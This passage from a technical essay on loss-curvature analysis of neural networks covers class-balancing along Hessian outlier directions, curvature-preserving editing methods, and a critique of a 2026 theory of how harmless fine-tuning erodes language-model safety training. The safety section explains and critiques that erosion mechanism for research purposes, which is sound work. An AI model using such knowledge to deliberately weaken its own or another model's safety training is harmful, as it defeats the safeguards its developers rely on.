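At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of equally common classes add up to zero, so to first order, any move that lowers the loss on some classes must raise it on others. The top eigenvectors are a natural place to look for such moves because differences between class-average gradients produce most of the outlier eigenvalues.

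The method was much less effective on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Using 45 of the expected 99 outlier directions, it reduced the standard deviation only from 16.28 to 16.02 points. On ISIC-2019, a set of skin-lesion images with very unequal class sizes, the standard deviation fell from 23.6 to 19.6 points, and the average class accuracy rose from 43.2% to 50.3%.

Vigna and Bontemps also argue that information about the classes is concentrated in nine directions out of 23.6 million. When they moved a total distance of 2 along a random direction in the bulk, the loss changed by less than 0.001 and no class accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

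But almost any random direction would have given this result. A random direction chosen without the restriction to the bulk would have had an expected 9/23,600,000 of its squared length in the top eigenspace. With the reported eigenvalues, that would have added only about 0.0002 to the loss. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the bulk, which could contain many directions that affect particular classes even if a random direction doesn't lie close to any of them.

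Their later fine-tuning experiment is more informative and suggests that the bulk does affect accuracy on individual classes. They trained the rebalanced network for 15 more epochs, removing each gradient's components along the top nine eigenvectors. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on cats and 3.4 points on dogs, and the standard deviation rose from 5.52 to 7.53. They recomputed the eigenvectors only once per epoch, so the updates may still have included some movement along the current top eigenvectors. A stronger test of whether the outliers are special would be to run the same class-balancing optimizer on nine directions chosen from the bulk.

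### How fine-tuning might disturb safety behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its safety training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose an explanation based on curvature. They measure safety by the probability of desired responses on a reference dataset and assume that the starting model already matches that dataset perfectly. The second-order term for any loss of safety then comes from the Fisher matrix F on that dataset. Their argument needs three further conditions:

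1. F has a few large eigenvalues, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. The initial fine-tuning gradient g is almost perpendicular to the top eigenvectors of F.
3. The product H_ft g, where H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, has a substantial component in the span of those eigenvectors.

Very small gradient steps over a total time t, the learning rate times the number of steps, move the parameters by approximately

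−tg + ½t²H_ft g

The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second doesn't. For example, let s be a sensitive direction and b a harmless one, with a fine-tuning loss of −b + sb and a safety loss of 50s². At the origin, the gradient points only along b, but the slope along s grows as b grows, so s reaches about −½t² after training for time t. The safety loss is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

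Springer and colleagues prove the drift into the sensitive directions from these conditions. The result holds when t is large enough for the second term to outweigh any remaining first-order movement, but small enough for the expansion to be accurate. They also state a general law that the safety loss grows at least in proportion to t⁴, but their proof does not establish it because it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

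A small change to the example shows that the gap matters. Changing the safety loss to 50(s + ½b²)² leaves its curvature at the origin the same, so all three conditions still hold. But the low-loss valley now bends along with the fine-tuning path, and at t = 0.2 the safety loss is about 10,000 times smaller than before. An appendix covers the case where the sensitive directions rotate but the drift outweighs the rotation, though its proof has the same t³ error.

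The measurements test only part of the theory. To check the first condition, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe responses and found that the eigenvalues of the resulting matrices fell quickly. But with one gradient per response, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues could be nonzero, whatever the true spectrum looked like.

They did not measure the third condition, on which the drift depends, and they say the second-order analysis takes too much computation. But computing H_ft g takes only one Hessian-vector product, so measuring it should be feasible for the 1.7- and 3-billion-parameter models they used.

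Instead, they fine-tuned the two models on seven datasets and calculated δᵀFδ, where δ is the change in the weights. With full fine-tuning, this score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage. The exception was a set of 100 instruction-following examples that other researchers had selected because they tend to weaken safety. The score grows with the length of δ, so a high value may reflect a larger update as well as a more harmful direction.

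With LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics problems left the larger model's harmfulness at 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before, so fine-tuning does not always make a model more harmful.

### Curvature depends on the dataset

If safety behaviour has high curvature, it might seem to belong with the shared abilities at the top of the spectrum in OLMo-2. That does not follow, because the two studies computed curvature on different data. For a dataset that mixes several kinds of example, the Hessian is the weighted average

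H = π₁H₁ + π₂H₂ + …

where πⱼ is the share of each kind and Hⱼ is its own Hessian. The table gives the curvature along three imaginary directions when examples of a rare skill make up different shares of the data.

| Direction | No rare examples | 0.1% rare | 50% rare | Only rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by all examples | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Used only by ordinary examples | 1 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0 |
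| Used only by the rare skill | 0 | 0.1 | 50 | 100 |

The rare skill can thus lie at either the bottom or the top of the same network's spectrum. A truncation computed on general text may discard directions the skill depends on, even if it keeps nearly all of the squared Frobenius norm.

Evidence from OLMo-2 fits this account. After the K-FAC edit, accuracy on very common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Accuracy on companies' chief executives, one of the rarest kinds in the test, fell by 78% of its original value. The ranking by frequency is approximate because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier model with different training data.

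*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) uses the dependence on data to teach a model new facts while preserving its other abilities. It uses K-FAC to approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix on a dataset that represents the abilities to preserve, then removes the high-curvature components from each update as the model trains on the new facts. Language models with up to 8 billion parameters learned most of the new facts this way, and their other abilities fell by less than 1% on average. Models can therefore learn new behaviour through changes along flat directions. The method protects only the abilities that the dataset represents, so a rare ability missing from it may still suffer.

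*CurvDelta* (2026) is stricter for both learning and unlearning, keeping only directions that combine low-curvature eigenvectors of both K-FAC factors. In the earlier example with curvatures 36, 9, 4 and 1, keeping the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue from each factor would leave only the direction with curvature 1. If κ is the largest curvature kept, then under the quadratic model a weight change ΔW along the kept directions in a layer raises the loss by at most ½κ‖ΔW‖², where ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm. This limit, too, applies only to the loss on the chosen data.

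The fine-tuning data also affect curvature. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* describes experiments that trained Pythia-70M, a small language model, on mixtures of fine-tuning and general text and then on general text alone. The larger the share of fine-tuning text, the more the second-order term contributed to the later change in the fine-tuning loss.

Before removing part of the spectrum, a user can estimate the damage to each important ability separately. For a planned weight change δ, the estimated change in loss on examples of ability j is gⱼᵀδ + ½δᵀHⱼδ, where gⱼ and Hⱼ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on those examples. This takes one gradient and one Hessian-vector product per ability. The gradient term is needed because a minimum of the average loss need not be a minimum for any single ability. Running the edited network on the same examples is a safer test,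 because the loss can look flat around confident answers that a large weight change would destroy.
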